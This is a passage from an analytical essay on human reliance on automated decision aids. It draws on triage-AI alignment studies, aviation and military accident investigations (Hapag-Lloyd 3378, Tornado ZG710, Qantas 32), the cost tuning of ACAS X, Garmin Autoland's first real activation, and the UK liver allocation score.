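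Experimenters first score the user on a few attributes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes two: how much priority a medic gives to saving the most lives, and how much to patients who are likely to recover well. The medic makes choices in short scenarios, one of which presents two casualties and asks for one of five courses of action. A medic who wants to save as many people as possible tends to favour patients with a good chance of survival, while another might start with the most critical.

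Because the same medic may choose differently from case to case, the researchers turn the answers into a probability distribution and compare it with the aid's. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P and Q are the two distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In a simplified case with two options, suppose a medic favours the larger number of lives in 80 per cent of scenarios. An aid that does so in 70 per cent has a divergence of 0.01 from the medic, and one that does so in 20 per cent has a divergence of 0.28.

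Comparing overall distributions can miss disagreements in individual scenarios. If a medic and an aid each favour the larger number in half of the scenarios, their divergence is zero, even if they never do so in the same scenario. Cohn and colleagues also estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 answers per person and scenario, but they had only about 12 for each attribute, and later six.

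The aids are mostly large language models, which the researchers steer with instructions and examples. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* supplies triage scenarios for testing this, with each answer labelled as high or low on an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew these attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. An unsteered model treats the thief first because of the injuries. When instructed to give weight to what people deserve, it treats the other person first and cites "moral merit".

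Cohn and colleagues took several attempts to find a link between medics' trust in an aid and how closely its priorities matched their own. Their trial with 32 medics, doctors and nurses found no significant link. They then simplified the scenarios and displayed a severity score for each injury. In the next experiment, alignment on the number of lives predicted trust and willingness to delegate, but alignment on recovery did not. A link for both kinds of alignment appeared only after the researchers rescored the same data with a new method, so that part of the result needs confirmation with new participants.

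McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report stronger results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Alignment concerned four attributes, including how much a medic favours members of their own unit and how much a patient's blame for the situation counts. When participants had to hand the decision to either an aid aligned with them or an unaligned one, they chose the aligned aid 85 per cent of the time. Alignment also weakly predicted how much they trusted an aid. The correlation was about 0.23, so alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

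The 85 per cent figure measures which of two aids medics prefer when they must choose one, not how many would rather have made the decision themselves or whether their patients would have done better. In the experiments by Cohn and colleagues, participants did not know whether a person or a machine had made the decisions they were rating, so the results may reflect trust in like-minded colleagues as much as trust in software.

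British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025 and told the medics only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results.

Delegating a decision is also a bigger step than taking advice. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the programme's contractors, the second phase began in April 2025 and aims at delegation with no human supervising individual decisions. Nobody would then correct a mismatch in priorities, or a mistake the aid had learned from the medic, before it affected the patient. The risk of a mismatch is a good reason to measure priorities beforehand.

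### When agreement replaces a check

An aid that mirrors its user will rarely contradict the user, even when the user is wrong. The experiments with controllers at Shannon could not reveal this drawback, because every solution the controllers received was workable. Westin warns that such aids can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an early report from MAHALO, illustrates how easily matching the user can be confused with performing well. It describes an aid that matches the controller as "doing the right thing" and one that doesn't as "doing a strange thing", although a colleague's safe but different solution would also count as strange.

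How much users lose with an aid that always agrees with them depends on how they would respond to disagreement. Suppose a user facing 1,000 choices between two options gets 100 wrong, and an independent aid also gets 100 wrong. They will disagree about 180 times, and the aid will be right in 90 of these cases. A user who follows the aid in half of the disagreements, regardless of which is right, corrects 45 mistakes and makes 45 new ones, so the total stays at 100. But if disagreement prompts a second look, the user might follow the aid in 60 of the 90 cases where it is right and only 30 of the 90 where it is wrong, which reduces the total to 70. With an aid that always agrees, the user still makes 100 mistakes and is probably more confident about each of them.

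This objection is weaker where the user has made no mistake for the aid to repeat, as when competent pilots differ on how many minutes a better hospital is worth. An aid that starts from the pilot's own weighting of time against hospital quality at least does not replace it without the pilot noticing, whereas the risk scores did replace the priorities of Green and Chen's participants unnoticed. It may also save time, although controllers saved only one second on their own solutions.

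An observer cannot easily tell medics' priorities from their mistakes. A medic's tendency to favour his or her own unit is a stable, measurable attribute, and an aid can reproduce it. But under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded person before another. Before tuning an aid to an attribute, somebody has to decide whether medics are entitled to differ on it, and measuring trust cannot settle that.

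Personal criteria are also less consistent than fixed ones. Two medics, each with an aid that shares their priorities, could treat casualties with the same injuries in a different order. Westin thinks the flight deck may be better suited to uniform procedures than to individual styles, and in a cockpit with two pilots it isn't obvious whose style the aid should copy. In medicine, McDougall's criticism of Watson for Oncology also raises the question of why the aid should share the doctor's priorities and not the patient's.

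MAHALO's proposal to let controllers set the separation margin suggests a compromise. The legal minimum of 5 nautical miles would stay fixed, and each controller would choose how much to add. A diversion aid could likewise fix limits such as minimum fuel and use the pilot's weights.

Such a compromise works better if the aid asks for priorities than if it infers them from past choices. The record of a pilot who has never thought about traffic at the alternate airport looks the same as that of a pilot who considered traffic and decided it did not matter. A model trained on that record would give traffic a weight of zero and recommend Hanover, the same airport the pilot would choose.

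## Accident investigations in which a system's built-in assumptions mattered

The researchers in these experiments mostly knew in advance what was wrong with an aid's advice. Accident investigators start from the outcome and have to work out what information a system gave the crew, how it produced that information, and whether anything else on board contradicted it. Their reports can't show how often people follow bad advice, but they describe systems in regular service and crews whose lives depended on the result.

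### A fuel prediction that left out the landing gear

Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 left Chania in Crete for Hanover on 12 July 2000 with 143 passengers, eight crew members and 16.8 tonnes of fuel. After take-off at 09:00 UTC, the Airbus A310's right main landing gear would not retract fully because a nut in its hydraulic actuator had worked loose. The crew tried four times to retract it, then left the gear down. The Austrian Unfalluntersuchungsstelle's report, *Flugunfall mit dem Motorflugzeug Type Airbus A310 am 12. Juli 2000* (2006), describes how this fault, harmless in itself, led to a crash two and a half hours later.

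The pilots relied on the flight management system (FMS), a computer that helps with navigation and predicts how much fuel will be left on landing. Airbus described the calculation in its comments on the draft report:

fuel left on landing = fuel on board now − fuel needed for the rest of the route

Sensors measured the fuel on board accurately throughout. The system calculated the fuel needed for the rest of the route from a stored model of the aircraft with its slats, flaps and landing gear retracted. The model accounted for changes in altitude and speed but not for drag from the extended gear, which roughly doubled fuel consumption.

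Both pilots believed that the prediction included the drag. Soon after the gear problem, the FMS indicated that they could not reach Hanover, and the captain took this to mean that it was counting the extra consumption. But Hanover could have dropped out of range even without any allowance for drag on the rest of the route, because the FMS did adjust for their lower speed and altitude, and the measured fuel already reflected what the climb had burned.

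The captain then entered Munich as the destination, and the FMS predicted that 3.3 tonnes of fuel would be left. The co-pilot repeated the calculation on the second FMS and also got more than 3 tonnes. The two results agreed because both units used the same model, so the second calculation could not reveal that the drag was missing from it.

At 09:57 the co-pilot compared fuel consumption with the flight plan. The aircraft had burned 8.4 tonnes, 2.9 more than planned. He added the fuel burned to the fuel remaining and got the original 16.8 tonnes. This ruled out a leak but could not show whether the remaining fuel was enough. The pilots had expected to burn more than planned and thought an economical descent would make up for some of the excess.

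As the prediction for Munich kept falling, the captain chose Vienna instead. The table shows the Austrian investigators' reconstruction of the fuel on board and the FMS prediction for Vienna, in kilograms. The last column is an additional calculation that doubles the fuel needed for the rest of the route. Doubling is reasonable because, by Airbus's figures, a lightly loaded A310 burns about 3.5 tonnes an hour in normal cruise and about 6.8 with the gear down.

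| Time | Fuel on board | Predicted need to Vienna | Predicted fuel left | Fuel left if the need is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:57 | 8,457 | 4,600 | 3,857 | −743 |
| 10:22 | 5,539 | 3,150 | 2,389 | −761 |
| 10:33 | 4,303 | 2,500 | 1,803 | −697 |
| 10:50 | 2,526 | 1,300 | 1,226 | −74 |
| 11:03 | 1,319 | 700 | 619 | −81 |

According to the doubled figures, Vienna was out of reach from the start. The pilots noticed the prediction falling, but air traffic control kept granting them shortcuts, and each one raised it again. The shortcuts also closed most of the real gap, as the last two rows show. While looking for an explanation, the pilots discussed "phantom fuel", the subject of a 1995 A310 bulletin.

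A rough calculation would have revealed the problem. Between 09:57 and 10:33 the aircraft burned about 6.9 tonnes an hour. At that rate, the fuel on board at 09:57 would last about 73 minutes, but the aircraft needed about 95 minutes to reach Vienna. The investigators thought an estimate of this kind was the crew's only remaining way to check the FMS. The airline's gear-down cruise tables stopped at 25,000 feet, and the aircraft was flying at 31,000.

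The co-pilot nearly found the answer in the manual. After the check at 09:57, he began reading out the chapter on flying with the gear down, but the captain interrupted, thinking it was only for preflight planning. The chapter prohibited using the FMS's "vertical mode" with the gear down. Fuel prediction is part of that mode, but the investigators found no explanation of the term in the manuals. The missing figures for 31,000 feet strengthened the captain's belief that the FMS was the right tool at that altitude. The airline's checklist also omitted an instruction in Airbus's original for crews to calculate their fuel consumption from the gear-down tables.

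### After the prediction fell below the minimum

At 10:34 the predicted fuel on arrival at Vienna dropped below 1.9 tonnes, the co-pilot's figure for 30 minutes of holding. Company rules now required the crew to divert to the nearest suitable airport. Zagreb was ten minutes away, and at their rate of consumption they would have arrived there with about 3 tonnes. The crew instead asked for direct routes to Vienna.

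A low-fuel warning came on at 11:01, and the captain declared an emergency six minutes later. At 11:09 the co-pilot suggested Graz, which was closer, but the captain preferred to continue. At 11:12 the co-pilot said that the FMS did not allow for drag, but the captain doubted it. Both engines failed on the approach, and the aircraft touched down about 660 metres short of the runway. Everyone survived, although 26 passengers suffered minor injuries in the evacuation.

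Automation bias fits the first part of this flight. Until 10:34, the crew relied on a wrong prediction even though the excess of 2.9 tonnes pointed to a problem. They did repeat the calculation and look for reasons for the decline, but all their later checks went through the FMS. This was a commission error that began with a poor model and poor documentation.

Reliance on the FMS does not explain the decision to pass Zagreb. The system's fuel prediction at 10:34 was still far too high, but it was below the airline's firm minimum, so a crew that followed the FMS and the company's rules would have diverted. The investigators attributed the decision to the captain's commitment to his plan. He was especially loyal to the company, and landing short of Vienna would have been the worst result for its business and a personal failure after he had already given up Hanover and Munich.

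Airbus objected that the FMS had not failed. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, the company insisted that it had never designed the system to predict fuel with the gear down. It also pointed to the ban on the vertical mode and to the line missing from the airline's checklist. The investigators nevertheless listed misleading documentation among the causes, along with the crew's breach of the fuel rules and sole reliance on the FMS, the incomplete checklist, and the airline dispatchers' failure to recalculate the fuel.

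The software worked as designed, as Airbus said, but the FMS continued to display a precise figure in a situation the designers had not intended it for. They had excluded that situation in a manual, using a term that pilots did not connect with fuel. The investigators recommended improving both the display and the documentation.

### A returning aircraft that met the criteria for a missile

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can launch missiles to destroy them. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, ZG710, as it returned to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died.

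The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The battery's operators were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming straight towards them. They checked the target with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no response. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

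The Patriot computer classified targets by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the system analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. Its criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

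The ministry's summary does not identify who set the criteria. It describes them as generic, which suggests that nobody had adapted them to this war, but it does not establish whether the manufacturer, the Army's planners or the battery was responsible for doing so.

Broad criteria reduce the risk of missing a real missile but increase the risk of mistaking something else for one. In a hypothetical example, a set of criteria catches every anti-radiation missile but also matches one in 10,000 friendly flights. In a campaign with 20,000 friendly flights and one enemy missile, it would produce an average of three alarms, two of them false. Operators could be told correctly that the system never misses a missile, trust its alarms for that reason, and be wrong about most of the targets it labels as missiles. The share of false alarms depends on how many such missiles the enemy fires, so criteria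 that suit one war may be dangerous in another.

The Ministry of Defence reports that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognizing generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. Crews who followed this training had little reason to ask how loosely a target matched the symbol on the screen.

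The operators also had little information that could contradict the symbol. The lack of an IFF response was already one of the classification criteria, so the IFF check was not an independent test. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted IFF mode common to all coalition aircraft, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery and could not see the wider air picture.

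The Board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might have helped. But waiting could have killed the operators if the missile had been real.

The shootdown was mainly a case of a poor model and missing information rather than a commission error, because the crew had so little information that could contradict the computer. The training could easily have encouraged automation bias, but there is no evidence that this crew ignored a sign that the target was friendly.

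### What later reviews made of Patriot, and the comparison with Aegis

Official accounts emphasized different causes. US Central Command's investigation, described in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and named the wide criteria and the rules of engagement as well as the IFF.

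*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) places more weight on the Army as an organization. It cites a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The review covered Patriot's performance in the whole war, including another misclassified coalition aircraft and an incident in which a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system. It found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. Other critics objected that training relied on rote drills instead of high-level judgement.

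Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher who concluded that Patriot operators showed automation bias, handing control to the machine while nominally keeping it. In some of the incidents, a person had approved an attack on a misidentified target. This is good evidence that human approval was a weak safeguard, but weaker evidence of automation bias, because someone with only the computer's classification to go on may approve the same target even after careful thought.

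Like the Army's Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system can identify targets automatically and, in one mode, fire without human input. But Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy has several qualified sailors identify a target and trains them to expect equipment faults.

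In 1988 the Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Their mistake therefore did not come from trusting the computer's output too much. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend.

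The comparison suggests that putting people in charge does not prevent such disasters. It does not show which approach is safer, because the incidents come from different wars and nobody has compared the number of incidents with the number of correct decisions under each approach.

The contrast in training is also not clear-cut. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the Navy's scepticism with a manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. The manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but it also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct response. A Navy crew that followed this instruction could have made the same mistake about ZG710.

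### A crew that stopped moving fuel

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 440 passengers, broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pieces of a turbine disc ripped open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring.

The A380's Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor (ECAM) displays alerts and procedures for dealing with faults. FlightGlobal reports that in the first few minutes, ECAM displayed an engine overheat warning, followed by many other messages. The crew reduced the engine to idle, watched it for 30 seconds and shut it down after a brief fire warning. They tried twice to discharge the fire extinguishers, but the display did not confirm that either attempt had worked. The crew then continued with the engine-failure procedure, which included starting an automatic transfer of fuel from the outer wing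 tanks.

A display later showed fuel leaking from the left wing. NYCAviation reports that as ECAM produced more messages about the fuel system, the crew decided against further fuel transfers because they were unsure whether the system was intact. Their caution made sense because moving fuel between tanks is useful only if the pumps, pipes and tanks can still hold and carry it, and moving fuel in a damaged wing could feed the leak.

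The pilots did not abandon the displayed procedures. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) writes in its investigation summary, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), that they landed safely after completing the required actions for the many failures. The final report, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, commends them for following standard operating procedures. They did set aside further fuel transfer after carrying out an earlier one.

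The crew also had trouble calculating the landing distance, because the damage had affected the brakes, wing devices and thrust reverser all at once. They eventually worked out that the runway at Singapore was long enough.

According to the ATSB's recommendations, reproduced in *Formal Safety Recommendations* (2022), the damage exceeded what had been modelled in the safety analysis for this type of engine failure. The rules by which ECAM selects and orders its messages are separate from that analysis. They were plausibly also meant for fewer simultaneous faults, but the ATSB's finding does not establish this.

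Qantas 32 is a counterexample to automation bias, because the crew let other evidence override a routine response. But they also had better evidence than the pilots of Flight 3378. Their display showed a fuel leak, which was a direct reason not to transfer fuel. The pilots of Flight 3378 had to interpret a fuel prediction that fell slowly and recovered after every shortcut. The difference in evidence may have affected the outcomes as much as each crew's willingness to question its instruments.

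### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators know how a flight ended, which makes some clues stand out more than they did at the time. The pilots of Flight 3378 had expected to use more fuel and knew that the gear was down, so the excess consumption was a less obvious warning to them than it seems now. One section of the Austrian report attributes the crew's behaviour to seven psychological effects, including confirmation bias, the availability heuristic and tunnel vision. These explanations are plausible, but explanations that fit are easy to find once the outcome is known, and the report offers no way to test one against another.

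Investigators may also have little evidence of what a crew was thinking. The cockpit voice recorder on Flight 3378 held only about 31 minutes, so it did not preserve the conversations at 09:57 or 10:34. The investigators relied mainly on flight data, radio traffic and the pilots' memories for those. The captain later suspected a sudden loss of fuel during the descent, and the investigators attributed this suspicion to the shortcuts, which had hidden the earlier trend. Pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment likewise "remembered" cues that had not been there.

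Accident reports also contain no count of the occasions when the same system helped, since a correct fuel prediction does not prompt an investigation. The Austrian investigators considered the FMS the most efficient and accurate way to predict fuel under normal conditions, and Kahn and colleagues note that the Army has used Patriot successfully for decades. Without a count of such successes, no one can calculate how often crews follow wrong advice or whether they would do better without the aid. The experiments with planted errors can compare performance with and without the aid, though only for the tasks and error rates the researchers chose.

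Accidents usually have several causes, and investigators cannot assign each one a numerical share of the responsibility. The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors for ZG710. It concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the shootdown, and that narrower criteria or a better view of the airspace might have prevented it too. Such a list does not show whether the criteria mattered more than the faulty IFF.

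The cause an inquiry emphasizes may depend on its purpose. In the Hapag-Lloyd case, Kaminski-Morrow reported that German prosecutors accused the captain of ignoring low-fuel warnings and flying past Zagreb. The investigators, whose task was to prevent future accidents rather than assign guilt, agreed that he had done both but also named the airline's checklist and Airbus's documentation. Even if the prosecutors were entirely right, blaming the captain would not correct the A310's fuel prediction, which ignores the landing gear.

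## What is known about the criteria inside deployed systems

Investigators worked out how the A310 predicted its fuel and how Patriot classified its targets only after each system had contributed to the loss of an aircraft. Outsiders can examine some other systems while they are in service. Aviation standards bodies publish the logic of a collision-avoidance system as computer code, and British health officials publish the factors that help decide who receives a donated liver. How much this openness helps depends on what is public and who can act on an objection.

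### How ACAS X weighs an alert against a near collision

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft and, in roughly the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS differs from its successor, ACAS X.

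TCAS follows if-then rules. It assumes that both aircraft will keep their present speed and direction, projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks the direction that leaves more height between them when they pass. It then searches for the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation. Its developers added many other rules, such as rules for uncertain tracks. A small change to one of these can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

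ACAS X replaces these rules with a large table of numbers. Designers give each unwanted event a numerical penalty. A near collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, gets a high penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert (from "climb" to "descend", for instance) gets a much lower one. For every situation in the table, a computer then works out which advice has the lowest expected penalty, the average over everything that might happen next.

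The computer does this by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment the aircraft would meet and works backwards. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. Another aircraft is approaching at the same altitude and is 30 seconds away. An alert now would cut the chance of a near collision to 0.1 per cent. Without one, there is an 80 per cent chance that in 15 seconds the other aircraft will be safely above or below, and a 20 per cent chance that the two will still be converging. If they are, an alert then leaves a 2 per cent chance of a near collision, and no alert leaves a 30 per cent chance.

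The calculation begins with the converging aircraft at 15 seconds. The penalty is 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30 for an alert and 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 for silence, so the table entry is "alert". The computer then goes back to 30 seconds, where the penalty for an immediate alert is 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 11. Waiting has a 20 per cent chance of leading to the 15-second situation, which has a penalty of 30, so the penalty for waiting is 0.2 × 30 = 6. The entry for 30 seconds is therefore "no alert yet".

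The next table repeats the calculation for three alert costs. The figures in brackets are the expected costs of the better and the worse choice.

| Cost of an alert | At 30 seconds | At 15 seconds, if still converging | Alerts per 1,000 encounters | Near collisions per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert (2 / 4.2) | Not reached | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | Wait (6 / 11) | Alert (30 / 300) | 200 | 4 |
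| 300 | Wait (60 / 301) | No alert (300 / 320) | 0 | 60 |

Raising the penalty for an alert from 1 to 10 removes 800 alerts and adds three near collisions, or one for every 267 alerts removed. At a penalty of 1, a near collision counts as much as 1,000 alerts, so removing 267 alerts does not justify adding one. At a penalty of 10, it counts as much as 100 alerts, so the same change is justified. As with the threshold for a medical flag, better data can improve the probabilities but cannot determine how many alerts a near collision should count for. At a penalty of 300, the system would never alert, and the optimization would still return this as the best policy.

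The penalty for reversing advice works similarly. Suppose a pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the other aircraft also starts to climb. If continuing leaves a 6 per cent chance of a near collision and reversing leaves 2 per cent, the expected penalties are 60 and 20, so the system reverses its advice only if the penalty for doing so is below 40. The table therefore includes the previous advice in each situation, along with the height difference, both vertical speeds and the time left.

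The real calculation also allows for random manoeuvres by the other aircraft and for delays in the pilot's response. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS X averages the table entries for all the positions the other aircraft might be in, weighted by how likely each position is. Some requirements don't fit into the table, so designers have the system apply further penalties during flight, for example to discourage a descent close to the ground.

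Some of the resulting advice would surprise a pilot. In Katz and colleagues' simplified version, the system gives no advice when a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it, because an alert would carry a penalty and no benefit. When another aircraft approaches at almost the same height, the system also waits to give advice until it is clearer which of the two will end up higher.

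### Who set the costs

The developers tuned ACAS X for 15 months. They simulated large numbers of encounters, measured near collisions and alerts, adjusted the logic by hand or with an optimization program, and simulated again. Katz and colleagues write that the balance between safety and unnecessary alerts had to meet the needs of several groups, including the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a European air traffic research project, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. They also mention preference elicitation, a family of methods for inferring from people's choices how they would make this trade-off. These methods could help because few pilots could say offhand how many alerts they would accept to prevent one near collision.

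Two standards organizations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, run the committees that approve aircraft collision avoidance systems by consensus. Regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions take part. The standard includes the logic as computer code, and manufacturers receive the finished table of numbers to install. The table is harder to read than a list of rules, but anyone who has it can test it on encounters and see which advisories it gives. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), for example, builds a mathematical model of the system's 16 possible advisories from the specification.

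*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. It also reports that, on one large set of encounters, ACAS X issued 52 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS (121,267 compared with 252,656) and reversed its advice 556 times, compared with 1,029 for TCAS.

Fewer alerts can also make flying safer, because pilots who hear many needless ones may stop trusting the system. The penalty assigned to each alert therefore reflects safety as well as annoyance. In the small example, a higher penalty always produced more near collisions, but it assumed that pilots respond equally well however often the system alerts. If frequent alerts slow their responses, a somewhat higher penalty could prevent collisions.

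Most of the evidence from systems in use concerns TCAS, which regulators still require. The rate of mid-air collisions between jet airliners has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, although flying hours have grown eightfold. Katz and colleagues consider TCAS an important contributor since the mid-1990s, but better radar and air traffic control also helped, so the decline does not measure the effect of TCAS alone.

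Airline pilots flew with the airliner version of ACAS X across the United States for nine months, and the trial led the system's developers to change the traffic warnings that precede its advice. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report each time they advise a manoeuvre, and regulators and researchers collect these reports. The reports showed where TCAS clashed with the way controllers route traffic, and ACAS X's developers used them to reduce unwanted alerts. Thousands of such reports can also reveal a badly chosen penalty for alerting.

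### Why pilots must follow the advice

TCAS and ACAS X only advise the pilot, who still flies the manoeuvre. But pilots' procedures give this advice priority over air traffic control instructions, and controllers must stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they know its crew is responding to an advisory.

One reason is time, since TCAS is designed for a pilot who starts the manoeuvre five seconds after the advice. A pilot who first searched the sky for the other aircraft, or asked the controller, could respond too late for a gentle manoeuvre to be enough.

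A second reason is that the two aircraft coordinate. If both carry the system, their units exchange messages to avoid choosing the same direction. One unit selects its advice first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other must then choose compatible advice. A pilot who overrides the advice therefore disrupts the plan for both aircraft. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one had followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advice. Katz and colleagues say one factor in the accident was that TCAS performs poorly when behaviour differs greatly from its assumptions.

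Simulations suggest how much the benefit of TCAS depends on crews' compliance. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 if both carry it and respond. If one of the two crews does not respond in one encounter out of ten, and its aircraft then behaves like one without TCAS, the remaining risk is 0.9/62 + 0.1/8, or about 2.7 per cent of the original. This is a reduction by a factor of 37 instead of 62. The loss of protection could be larger, because a crew that manoeuvres in the wrong direction does more harm than one that does nothing. The factor of 62 is therefore a poor guide to the risk reduction in service unless crews respond as the simulation assumes.

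A pilot also has less to weigh than in a diversion. The designers had to make a difficult trade-off between near collisions and needless alerts. By the time the pilot hears the advice, most of the nuisance of a needless alert has already happened, and almost the only question left is which manoeuvre keeps the aircraft apart. No pilot could reasonably object to that goal. The important disagreements arose earlier, among the regulators, manufacturers and unions, who had months to discuss them.

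In Skitka's experiments, following an instruction without checking the gauges was the mistake the researchers were looking for. Under collision-avoidance procedures, pilots are expected to do something similar, and the checking is done through simulation before approval and monitoring afterwards. This arrangement would suit few other decisions. The crew of Flight 3378, for example, had time to question their fuel prediction, and no other aircraft depended on their accepting it.

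Obeying a decision aid cannot help in situations that its designers' limits leave uncovered. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, the first mid-air collision of a jet airliner in nine years. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to extend ACAS X to helicopters.

### An aircraft that chose its own airport

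Garmin Autoland can choose an airport, fly there and land without a pilot's help. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports the system's first activation in service. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged by itself when the cabin pressure fell below a set level, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

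Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they deliberately left the system in control as an exercise of "conservative judgment", according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports some initial confusion and that the pilots chose to monitor Autoland because flying conditions were complex. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA confirmed that the system activated and said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The evidence that the landing took place is therefore strong, but the account of the pilots' reasons comes from their employer.

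Autoland meanwhile announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, according to King Air Magazine. The announcement was false. A computer cannot easily tell whether a pilot is conscious, so the designers used low cabin pressure as a substitute. This is sensible, because people without oxygen soon lose consciousness at that altitude, but low pressure evidently triggered the announcement even though these pilots were wearing masks. The false announcement probably did little harm, because it told controllers to expect an aircraft that would not respond to instructions, which was roughly true while Autoland was flying.

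The operator's chief executive said that the system had selected a suitable airport "per Garmin criteria". He did not list the criteria, and a list alone would not explain the choice, because each of the three airports in the earlier example ranked first under some setting of the same three criteria. To judge whether Autoland would take a longer flight to avoid a crosswind, a pilot would also need the limits and weights, or a way to try out cases.

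This matters little for a passenger whose only pilot has collapsed, since almost any suitable runway is better than none. It matters more when conscious pilots leave the system engaged, because they adopt its choice of airport when they could choose one themselves. Nothing in the accounts suggests that another airport would have been better that day, or that the pilots accepted this one without thinking. Although a single successful landing is good evidence that Autoland can complete the task, it is weak evidence of how well the system chooses airports.

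### The score that ranks liver patients

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, introduced a national scheme for offering livers. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient mainly by need. Now, when a deceased donor's liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for most adults on the national list, and the scheme offers the liver to the patient with the highest score.

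The score is a subtraction:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both terms cover only the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 patient characteristics that enter the calculation, such as age and blood test results, and six donor characteristics. The weights come from statistical models of earlier patients' outcomes.

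The five-year horizon can put younger patients at a disadvantage. Take two hypothetical patients, with survival in years:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with this liver | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without a transplant | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| **Five-year score** | **0.9** | **2.0** |
| Whole life, with this liver | 40 | 15 |
| Whole life, without a transplant | 8 | 3 |
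| **Lifetime gain** | **32** | **12** |

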